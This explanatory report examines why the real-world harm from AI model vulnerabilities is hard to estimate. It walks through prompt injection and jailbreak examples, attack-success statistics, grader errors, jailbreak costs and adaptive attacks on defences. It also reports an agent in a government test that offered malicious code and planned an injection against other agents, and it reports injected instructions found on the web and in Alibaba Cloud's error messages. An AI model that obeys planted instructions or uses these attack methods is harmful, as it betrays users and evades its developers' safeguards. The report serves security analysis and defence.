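# Why practitioners struggle to estimate the real-world severity of AI model vulnerabilities

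## What is a model vulnerability, and what does its severity mean?

A model vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make an AI model, or a product built on one, act against the intentions of its developer or user. Researchers often find such weaknesses. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day in the first half of August 2025 on flaws in AI tools, including ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

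There are far fewer records of anyone losing money or data to such attacks. In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google's security staff describe searching a large archive of the public web for hidden instructions aimed at AI systems. They found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and private experiments, and few signs of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Someone deciding whether a newly reported flaw is an emergency or can wait until next month therefore has good evidence that the attack works, but very little about how much harm it would do.

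### Jailbreaks and injections

Safeguards are the training, filters, access limits and monitoring that developers use to try to prevent misuse of their models. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Suppose a school offers a homework helper that its developer has trained to discuss essay topics but not to write essays. If a pupil asks for an essay as a character's speech in a play, and the helper writes it, the pupil has jailbroken the helper. If the same framing also gets the helper to provide exam answers, lab reports and everything else it should refuse, the pupil has found a universal jailbreak.

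Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text in. For example, someone opens a translation app, asks it to forget translating and write a poem about cheese, and gets the poem. It is indirect when the text is in a web page, email or file that the model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes recruiting software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

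An AI agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by sending email, running code or making payments. If a user asks it to book a table for four, an agent can open the restaurant's website and fill in the form, while a chatbot without tools can only suggest a place to eat.

Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used references, the OWASP list of the top risks for language-model applications and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both class it as one. Willison (2024), who coined the term prompt injection, treats the two as separate. In his view, an injection requires combining a developer's trusted prompt with someone else's untrusted text, while a jailbreak targets the safety filters in the model itself.

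It is useful to distinguish jailbreaks from indirect prompt injections because they harm different people. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets what they wanted. The victim is a third party, such as a teacher marking an AI-written essay or, in a grave case, the target of a fraud. Sometimes nobody can identify a victim, a difficulty raised in *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper on attacks that plant security holes in AI-written code. An indirect injection usually harms the user or the user's employer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message instructs the agent to mark a note about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, with no sign that anything went wrong.

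### Flaw, exploit, attempt, loss

People arguing about model security often confuse four different things. In the recruiting example, the flaw is that the model may follow instructions it finds in a document. A working exploit is a specific sentence that gets a CV past a specific product. An attempt occurs when a real candidate sends such a CV to a real employer, and a loss occurs when the employer interviews the wrong person.

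Most cases drop out at some stage. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and added results from two services that scan the internet for exposed machines. Keyword matching found 31,206 candidates. About half were tutorials, news stories and the like, which left 15,387 real injections. Many of those were defensive, with roughly 4,000 meant to protect a site's content and 3,000 to unmask AI bots. The most common template told the model to return random numbers.

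The team then tried injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied up to 8% of the time, and compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Even a successful injection of this kind would often do the victim no more harm than producing a useless answer. The study therefore documents thousands of attempts but doesn't measure any loss. Evidence of more hostile injections has a similar limit. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. This is evidence that criminals are trying the technique, but it doesn't show how many assistants obeyed.

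The word "incident" makes the steps even harder to tell apart. *Mind the Gap*, by Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, adopts a cybersecurity definition in which an incident is anything that actually or potentially endangers a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it counts what testers find in exercises as incidents. A narrower definition covers only events outside tests in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, but neither definition requires a loss.

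### Severity and risk

Severity is how much harm a flaw could do if someone exploited it. Risk combines severity with the probability that someone will. An injection flaw in an agent that pays invoices may be severe and still carry little risk in a year when nobody tries it, while a petty flaw that thousands of people exploit may cost more in total. A simple relation holds the pieces together:

*expected yearly harm = attempts per year × probability of success × loss per success*

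Tests help estimate the middle term. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to inject instructions into agents built on 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. This attack success rate, the share of attempts that the test's grader counts as successful, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom know either, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to one-shot attacks. They also state that the results don't measure how often attacks happen.

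The competition doesn't measure the other two terms, the number of attempts and the loss per success. Searches of the public web find only some of the attempts. Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but the archive it searched leaves out most social media, and nobody can scan the world's private inboxes and shared documents that way. The loss per success depends on what the victim has connected to the model, which the tester doesn't know.

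Because the terms multiply, uncertainty about one of them carries over to the expected harm. If the number of yearly attempts is known only to within a factor of a hundred, the expected harm is at least that uncertain, even if a laboratory has measured the success rate carefully. The terms are also correlated. Attackers weigh effort against reward, so a flaw that becomes easier or more lucrative to exploit should attract more attempts.

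Jailbreaks fit the relation less well. A test records a success when the model gives the forbidden answer, but harm occurs only if someone acts on that answer, which a test of the model alone cannot measure. Even then, the jailbreak's severity should reflect only the capability gain (also called uplift), which is what the attacker can do with the flaw beyond what other available tools already allow.

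Some of the unsafe answers a model gives to jailbreak prompts would have come without the jailbreak. The benchmark body MLCommons corrects for this by comparing answers to plain requests with answers to disguised ones. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points overall. On suicide and self-harm, plain requests drew unsafe answers 14.06% of the time and jailbreaks raised that to 16.05%, an increase of about 2 points. Treating the full 16% as the effect of jailbreaking would overstate it about eightfold.

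In practice, people who rate severity tend to think of the worst plausible outcome, but the relation requires the average loss. CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws from 0 to 10, also rates severity, and a high score does not predict losses.

### Why a model flaw is harder to pin down than a software bug

An ordinary bug is in a known piece of code. Its entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, can name the affected product, and a patch often removes the bug. Attacks on models work through the input. Bieringer and colleagues observe that an attack may therefore appear in one query and not in the next, and that there are dozens or even hundreds of known methods for constructing a harmful input. The same attack can also succeed on one run and fail on another, since models usually choose their words partly at random, so a product's vulnerability to it is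 a percentage rather than a yes or no. Willison reports that in August 2026 Rehberger described an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time.

Severity also depends on the product around the model. Bieringer and colleagues imagine an attacker who makes a vision system confuse red with green, which would be dangerous in a self-driving car but trivial at a supermarket checkout that sorts apples. For a model with tools, David C defines the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. The same injected sentence might produce an odd reply from a chatbot and a bank transfer from an agent with payment access. A severity rating for the model alone has to average over these cases or pick one.

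Model vulnerabilities can also be harder to fix than conventional software flaws. In SQL injection, a web attack nearly 30 years old, the attacker enters database commands where a site expects ordinary data. Programmers can prevent this with queries that keep user input separate from the commands. David C argues that language models have no such separation, because a model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Training and filters make attacks less likely to succeed but don't remove the weakness. Adam Gavish (2026) agrees in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem to "solve" and move on from.

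Hard limits outside the model can still block a particular attack. When a researcher got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer through its web tool, Anthropic stopped the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched. This blocked the exploit but did not make the model itself harder to manipulate.

Success rates for attacks on AI agents have become very low in some recent tests. In a trial Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts worked against three current Anthropic models running in Claude Code's "auto mode", which automatically screens the agent's actions. In a public challenge, about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email agent all failed. These good results count against the view that any casual attacker can compromise an agent.

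But even if the 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%. The attempts were not independent, because they came from 72 scenarios. Such a test also does not cover kinds of attack the testers left out. Rehberger's attack, published within weeks of the Trajectory Labs result, targeted auto mode and succeeded without the model obeying a planted instruction. Willison accepted a reader's point that this was not strictly prompt injection, but it is still a model vulnerability, because an outsider made the product act against its user.

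Finally, the models keep changing. Those in the 2026 competition date from 2025, and developers have since released successors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported attack success rates near 100% in an earlier contest. Some of the fall to single digits in 2026 is probably progress, but the contests used different tasks, and the later one counted an attack as successful only if the agent's reply also concealed it.

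A new model can introduce a flaw that weaker models don't have. MLCommons describes a capability threshold for disguised requests. A model below the threshold fails to decode the disguise and answers harmlessly, while a model above it understands the request and complies unless its safety training covers that disguise.

### Attacks and accidents

Agents also do damage when nobody has attacked them. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection by the data-security company Cyera, contains 188 such cases. If an agent deletes the wrong files or clears a live database by mistake, that is an accident, not a model vulnerability in the sense used here, however much damage it does. The relation above does not apply to accidents, because there are no attack attempts to count.

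Some cases are hard to classify. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents internet access for a hacking test, with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 runs. In the worst instance, an agent offered malicious code to a real software project and planned a prompt injection against other people's coding agents. Nobody had attacked the agent under test, so its conduct doesn't meet the definition of a model vulnerability. If the injection had worked, it would have exploited a vulnerability in the other agents, with an AI as the attacker.

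Incident databases rarely separate attacks on AI systems from other incidents. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections and found only one that concentrated on the security of AI systems. Most also included ethical failures, ordinary cyberattacks or people using AI to harm others. Totals from these collections therefore don't measure harm from model vulnerabilities unless someone first sorts the entries by whether the AI was attacked.

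## What does a successful attack in a test show about possible harm?

A successful attack in a test shows that someone got a model to misbehave under that test's conditions. Whether it is evidence of possible harm elsewhere depends on which requests the testers chose, how many tries they allowed, how much money and effort they spent, and who or what graded the answers. In one study, for example, the same attack on the same three models scored 96% with one grader and under 3% with another.

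### What the percentage counts

In the injection competition described earlier, the attack success rate was the share of attacks that worked. In studies of jailbreaks, it is usually the share of forbidden requests for which the attacker got an answer, however many attempts each one took, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. If a tester tries 50 requests 100 times each, and 40 of them are answered once, the success rate by the usual count is 80%, although only 40 of 5,000 attempts (0.8%) worked.

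Some requests that tests treat as forbidden are harmless. Among 160 such requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues found, for example, a question about how the subscription model of adult websites works. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the set counted as successes without any jailbreak. Test sets can also repeat the same request. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular set, ask for bomb-making instructions, so a weakness on that one subject counts 24 times. The attacks vary too. MLCommons notes that testers often work from informal collections, so two organisations reporting on "jailbreaks" may have tried quite different ones.

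### Repeated tries

An attacker who gets a refusal can ask again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)^k*

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and about a 98% chance in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise one paper's comparison, which reported an 89% success rate for the paper's own method and 31% for a rival. The paper had collected 392 answers per request for its own method but only one for the rival, so those figures can't show which method is stronger.

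Simply repeating a request can produce much of the success that researchers credit to clever jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests, unaltered, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test at an ordinary randomness setting, with 50 requests and 100 answers to each. Their stricter grader counted a success for half of the requests. Llama 2 is an old model and many of the 160 requests were mild, but the results show that a single refusal is not proof of safety.

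The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another. Neither assumption holds in practice. One reason is that some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose the average success rate is 1% per try. If every request has a 1% chance, 100 tries at each will unlock about 63% of them. But if one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the average is still 1%, and 100 tries at each will unlock only 1% of them.

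Real models fall in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe how the chance of success varies across requests with a Beta distribution, a family of curves that can be bell- or U-shaped. Under that assumption, the share of requests still unanswered after *N* tries shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−α, where α is a number fitted to the data. Suppose 37% of requests are still unanswered after 100 tries. If α is 0.4, about 15% remain after 1,000. Under the simple formula with *p* = 1%, only 0.004% would remain.

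Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that which attack works better can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

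Researchers disagree about how far such curves can be trusted. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a power law in both maths problems and jailbreaks. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that jailbreak success follows a clean power law. Extrapolations from a hundred tries to a million are therefore poorly supported.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated attempts only count if either the prompt or the model's response varies. Repeatedly sending the same prompt to a system that always gives the same reply counts as a single try. An attacker does better than the formula predicts if they learn from each refusal, and worse if the provider suspends their account after ten refusals.

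In indirect prompt injection, the attacker can instead spread the tries over many victims. The lowest success rate in the injection competition was 0.5%. If a message with that success rate reached 10,000 similar agents, it would work on about 50 of them on average. The actual number could be far from 50, since agents running the same model tend to respond to the same text in the same way.

### Who grades the answer

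The 96% and the 3% at the start of this section come from Nguyen and colleagues, who ran eight jailbreaks on three small open models and graded the answers in three ways. One jailbreak translates the request into a language rare in training data. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave it 96.0%. A trained classifier gave it 62.7%, and a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was gave it 2.7%.

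Nguyen and colleagues caution that disagreement between graders doesn't show which one is wrong. But they also read 50 answers that the classifier's selection step had picked from one of the models, and in 31 of them the model had only translated the request back into English. No grader was always the strictest. For example, a jailbreak that wraps the request in science fiction scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the language model grader.

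In 2024, Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce a paper that reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but they got mostly empty or incoherent answers. They had people rate 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared several automatic graders with the human ratings. On average, keyword matching scored answers 0.48 higher than people did, while their own grader, StrongREJECT, scored them 0.01 higher. StrongREJECT gives a refusal zero and otherwise averages two ratings, for how specific and how convincing the answer is. This filters out most empty answers, but a detailed answer that is confidently wrong can still score well.

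Even a good grader can mislead when successes are rare. On average,

*measured rate = true rate × share of successes caught + (1 − true rate) × share of failures passed*

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, checked its automatic grader against human labels on 600 answers. The grader missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. With those error rates, a true success rate of 80% would be measured as 62%. A true rate of 1% would be measured as 3%, and three quarters of the recorded successes would be false. In the same check, the grader flagged two successes among 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the human reviewers rejected both.

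Repeated tries increase the chance that a grading error will make an attack look successful. If a grader wrongly counts 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and its errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of making at least one such error over 100 failed attacks. With 100 tries per request, a model that never complied would appear vulnerable on about nine requests out of ten.

### The jailbreak tax

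An answer can be on topic and detailed and still be worse than what the model could normally produce. Checking this on dangerous questions requires experts, and often an unrestricted copy of the model for comparison. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse school maths, for example, then jailbroke them and marked the results. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the model loses:

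*tax = (accuracy before − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ accuracy before*

The jailbreak tax is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken, so a fall from 90% correct to 45% is a tax of 50%. Across eight jailbreaks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. It was small when the prompt was filled with examples of compliance and largest when another model repeatedly rewrote the request. It was no smaller for more capable models.

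That last finding hasn't held up for newer models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, with the longest thinking time, lost 7.7%. Part of the difference arises because many of the jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher that weaker models fail to decode. The two studies used different model families and attacks. The newer one is the better guide to what a skilled attacker would get, because most of its 28 jailbreaks came from experienced testers attacking real safeguards.

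The strongest attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's performance on multiple-choice questions by only 2%. The attack automatically searches for text that gets past Anthropic's filters, and it got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology questions through on three protected models. Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, however. The loss in performance was larger on questions that needed more reasoning, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary trial on a longer task that required the model to act as an agent. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe. That advice seems right for questions of fact, but whether it is right for long tasks is still an open question.

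### Does a correct answer help anyone?

A model may answer biology exam questions correctly and still be little help to someone at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless stand-in. Half of the participants could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time.

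The models' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, were off, so the AI group already had much of what a jailbreaker tries to obtain. The difference between the groups directly measures how much more people could do with the models than with an ordinary web search.

The gain was small at most. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

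This is evidence against a large effect in 2025, but it doesn't show that there was none. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The trial is also out of date as a guide to present models. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only towards the end. The models often made mistakes when participants needed exact genetic sequences or the right materials, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised tools have improved in this area. They warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. It tested novices with four hours of training in using AI, so it is weak evidence of how much a trained biologist would gain. The results also don't carry over to hacking, where a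 model can often write and run the code itself and no manual skill is needed.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

Success rates don't measure effort, so some testers now also report how much effort an attack takes. Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute measures it in expert time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he says that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, but that his team had still jailbroken every system it tested.

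FAR.AI measures cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, many of them from public forums and code repositories. Software combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced tester put together 500 more by hand. In June and July 2026, the team tested them on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. They first tried each candidate on a few requests, then tested only the promising ones on the full set of 72 per field. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a field.

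| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert candidates | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000 |

The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch announcement, gives an average, which is the cost of the search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. By that measure, a Grok 4.5 jailbreak for cyber attacks cost $24. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and has to check that it is reliable. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who screens candidates cheaply, tests the survivors on about a hundred requests and stops at the first that passes. They adjusted for candidates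 that were near-copies of each other. For this attacker, the Grok 4.5 cyber jailbreak cost $206, and a Gemini 3.1 Pro jailbreak cost between $307 and $581, depending on the field.

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. When 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such candidates would work, and $14,000 is what it would cost to find a working one at that rate. The figure therefore depends on how many candidates FAR.AI tried as well as on the model, and a larger search that found nothing would have produced a higher one. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok or Gemini either, and their figures are the same.

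All these costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out the attacker's time. The study also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or gave anyone a capability they lacked. But its grader missed nearly a quarter of successes, so a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would have scored about 69% and failed the test. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

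Despite those limits, the results show that getting past the safeguards of some leading models was cheap in mid-2026. If few people have done serious harm with these models, the price of a jailbreak is unlikely to be the main reason. The severity of a jailbreak also depends on which other models are available. A flaw in a well-protected model gives an attacker little if they can get the same help from an equally capable model for $58, but much more if no other model can provide it.

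### Attackers who adapt

FAR.AI chose its jailbreaks in advance. It left out methods that adjust to a model's responses, because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. These methods are often the most effective against strong defences, and they include the automated search that Zhu and colleagues used against Anthropic's filters. "None found" for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore means only that they resisted a broad set of known jailbreaks.

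Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, show how much difference it can make to adapt attacks to a defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the reported attack success rate was near zero, usually from tests against a fixed list of old attacks. The team attacked each defence with methods that generate a text, score how well it worked, and use the score to generate a better one. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

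Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Two that use special prompts to keep a model focused on the user's task let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but over 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injections, the share rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that screen for malicious text, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

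These figures are higher than those from the injection competition, where 8.5% of attempts against the most vulnerable model succeeded, largely because the two count different things. The competition counted every attempt, including the failures before a success, while Nasr and colleagues kept refining an attack and counted whether it eventually succeeded. They gave their attackers ample computing power and, against the filters, a running score of how suspicious each text looked. Few criminals would have such help. The study shows that a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of a strong defence. It doesn't show how often attacks on real products succeed, and Nasr and colleagues state that they did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break.

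### What tests of agents leave out

Several of these results come from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI agent handles email, files and chat messages while some of the text it reads contains hidden instructions. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task. The same attack would cause harm in a real office only if the hidden instructions reached an agent, the agent had permission to do what the attacker wanted, and nobody stopped it.

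AgentDojo puts the attacker's text where the agent will read it. In practice, a spam filter may catch the email, or the agent may never open the page. The text's format also matters. The smaller models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed hidden instructions far less often when a web page kept its structure. AgentDojo also supplies the tools the attack needs, and no user has to approve a payment or message before it is sent.

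A made-up example shows how much these steps could matter. Suppose an injection works 95% of the time once a model reads it. If one copy in 20 reaches an agent, half of those agents have the necessary permission, and users stop half of the remaining actions, about 1.2% of copies succeed. If half of the copies reach an agent, every agent has the permission, and users approve every action, 47.5% succeed. Both sets of numbers are plausible for some workplace, and the benchmark result is 95% in both cases.

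Human approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it seems. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections contained nothing obviously harmful. Some presented the attacker's request as a routine step in the user's task, such as a check to complete or a record to update. A filter that checks such text out of context may well let it through, and a busy employee asked to approve one more routine step may not look closely either.

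A company can check which tools its agents may use and which actions need approval, and it can test how often its staff approve something they shouldn't. Predicting how many hostile messages will arrive is much harder, because that depends on what attackers choose to do.

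## Which attacks on AI models have caused harm outside tests?

The best-documented harm from prompt injection outside a test is probably the compromise of Cline, an AI coding tool, in February 2026. An intruder published an altered version of the program, and developers downloaded it about 4,000 times, but nobody is known to have lost data or money. Criminals have used jailbreaks in larger thefts, but it is harder to tell how much the jailbreaks helped them.

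The evidence for cases that people cite as real-world attacks varies widely. In a demonstration, researchers make an attack work on a live product. In an attempt, someone finds hostile text aimed at AI systems, with no sign that any system followed it. A success requires evidence that an attack worked on someone who had not agreed to be tested. A measured loss also requires a figure for the damage.

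### Demonstrations

People often cite *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that elaborate attacks on AI products are already happening. The paper compares prompt injection to malware and divides an attack into up to seven stages. Planted text reaches the model, and a jailbreak overcomes its refusals. The attack may then gather information about the product, persist in stored data, receive new instructions from outside and spread to other users before it carries out the attacker's goal.

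Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. Of these, 35 were researchers' own demonstrations or studies, including EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, and Morris II, a self-copying email attack. In their abstract, they report at least 21 attacks that covered four or more stages, while their yearly counts add up to 22.

These demonstrations are still useful evidence of severity, because many of them worked on products that companies use every day. In one, sharing a document or calendar invitation was enough to make Google's Gemini Enterprise leak corporate data. In another, GitHub's coding assistant inserted a security hole that got past human reviewers. A third, on a Salesforce product, required buying a $5 web address. An attacker who repeated any of these before the vendor fixed the flaw could have done real damage.

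Brodt and colleagues also found that none of the three attacks from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since. They interpret this as attacks becoming more sophisticated. But almost all the entries come from researchers, so the trend mainly reflects what researchers chose to build and what newer products allowed them to do, and it is poor evidence about criminals.

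The exception among the 36 is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, someone persuaded it to hand over $47,000, which Brodt and colleagues call the first real-world financial impact of such attacks. But Freysa was a public game in which players paid for each message and tried to talk the agent into releasing the prize money. Although the sum is known exactly, the players staked their money knowing that someone might win it. The attack needed only three of the seven stages, so the number of stages doesn't reliably indicate the size of the loss.

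### Hostile text on the web

To find out what attackers were doing, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month, for a study published in April 2026. It first searched for phrases common in prompt injections. Google then used its Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage belonged naturally in its page, and people checked the results. The phrase search alone could not have given a useful count of attacks, because most matches were research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection.

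Some of the real injections were instructions to change the assistant's tone or add useful context to a summary. Others were meant to promote a business or keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A few were meant to steal data, and several were commands to delete the user's files. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and the theft attempts were similarly crude.

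If malicious injections kept rising by 32% every three months, they would triple in a year, but Google gives no absolute figures. The rise could have been from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Only a much larger increase would show that injection had become a common crime.

The method may also make attackers look less capable than they are, because searching for popular phrases finds people who copy them. Google acknowledges that the search could miss unusual phrases. An attacker who wants one company's files also has little reason to post the injection on a public page, since emailing it to the company would be more direct. The study is good evidence that crude injections dominate the open web, but much weaker evidence about targeted attacks.

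Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached the more alarming conclusion in March 2026 that attackers were actively "weaponizing" indirect prompt injection. Its main example, from December 2025, is a scam advertisement for "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. However, Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against an ad-checking system in use.

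Twelve further cases range from a demand to print the word "cabbage" five million times to an instruction to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Unit 42 rates three of the twelve as critical and five as high. It bases these ratings on each writer's intent because it has little information about which attacks succeed. It therefore gives a critical rating to a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database, even if no agent with database access ever reads it. It gives the same rating to a notice on a personal website that asks for a company's contact details.

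Such a rating leaves out the probability of success, which may be close to zero for many of these texts. Among the injections in Unit 42's data, 28.6% tried to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% tried to destroy data. The second figure may overstate the danger, because Google found similar destructive commands and thought most of them were experiments or pranks.

The two studies' findings are more alike than their conclusions suggest. Both found many crude injections and a few with criminal aims, but neither found a victim. All the successful injections that Khodayari and colleagues recorded came from their own trials. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint, another security company, published similar evidence in the same week as Google.

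### Alibaba Cloud's messages to agents

A company can also send hostile instructions to its own customers' agents. In early December 2026, a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool found that ordinary requests had begun to fail, and that some error messages contained a long English text addressed to the AI agent making the requests. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the text asked for the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task and operating instructions.

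Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent such prompts, saying they were meant to counter suspected automated abuse and that it would stop returning them. It said the user's agent had made requests at a high rate. However, the developer also got the text in reply to a single request labeled as coming from the official tool. An earlier hour of heavy use might explain this, but The Hacker News considers the matter unsettled.

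The sender admitted the attempt, which is unusually strong evidence that it happened, but there is no evidence that it succeeded. The developer supplied none of the information, and nothing published shows that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any data.

The incident also shows that a search of the web can miss such attacks. These instructions were in replies from a service the user had chosen to trust, and they appeared only under certain conditions. Another forum user couldn't reproduce them. Neither Google's archive nor a scan of suspicious websites would have contained them.

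### Attacks through the software supply chain

An attacker who can alter a popular program before its maker distributes it can reach all its users at once. In July 2025, someone altered Amazon Q this way, an AI coding assistant that runs inside a code editor. 404 Media reported that the intruder had added a prompt telling the assistant to wipe users' files and cloud resources.

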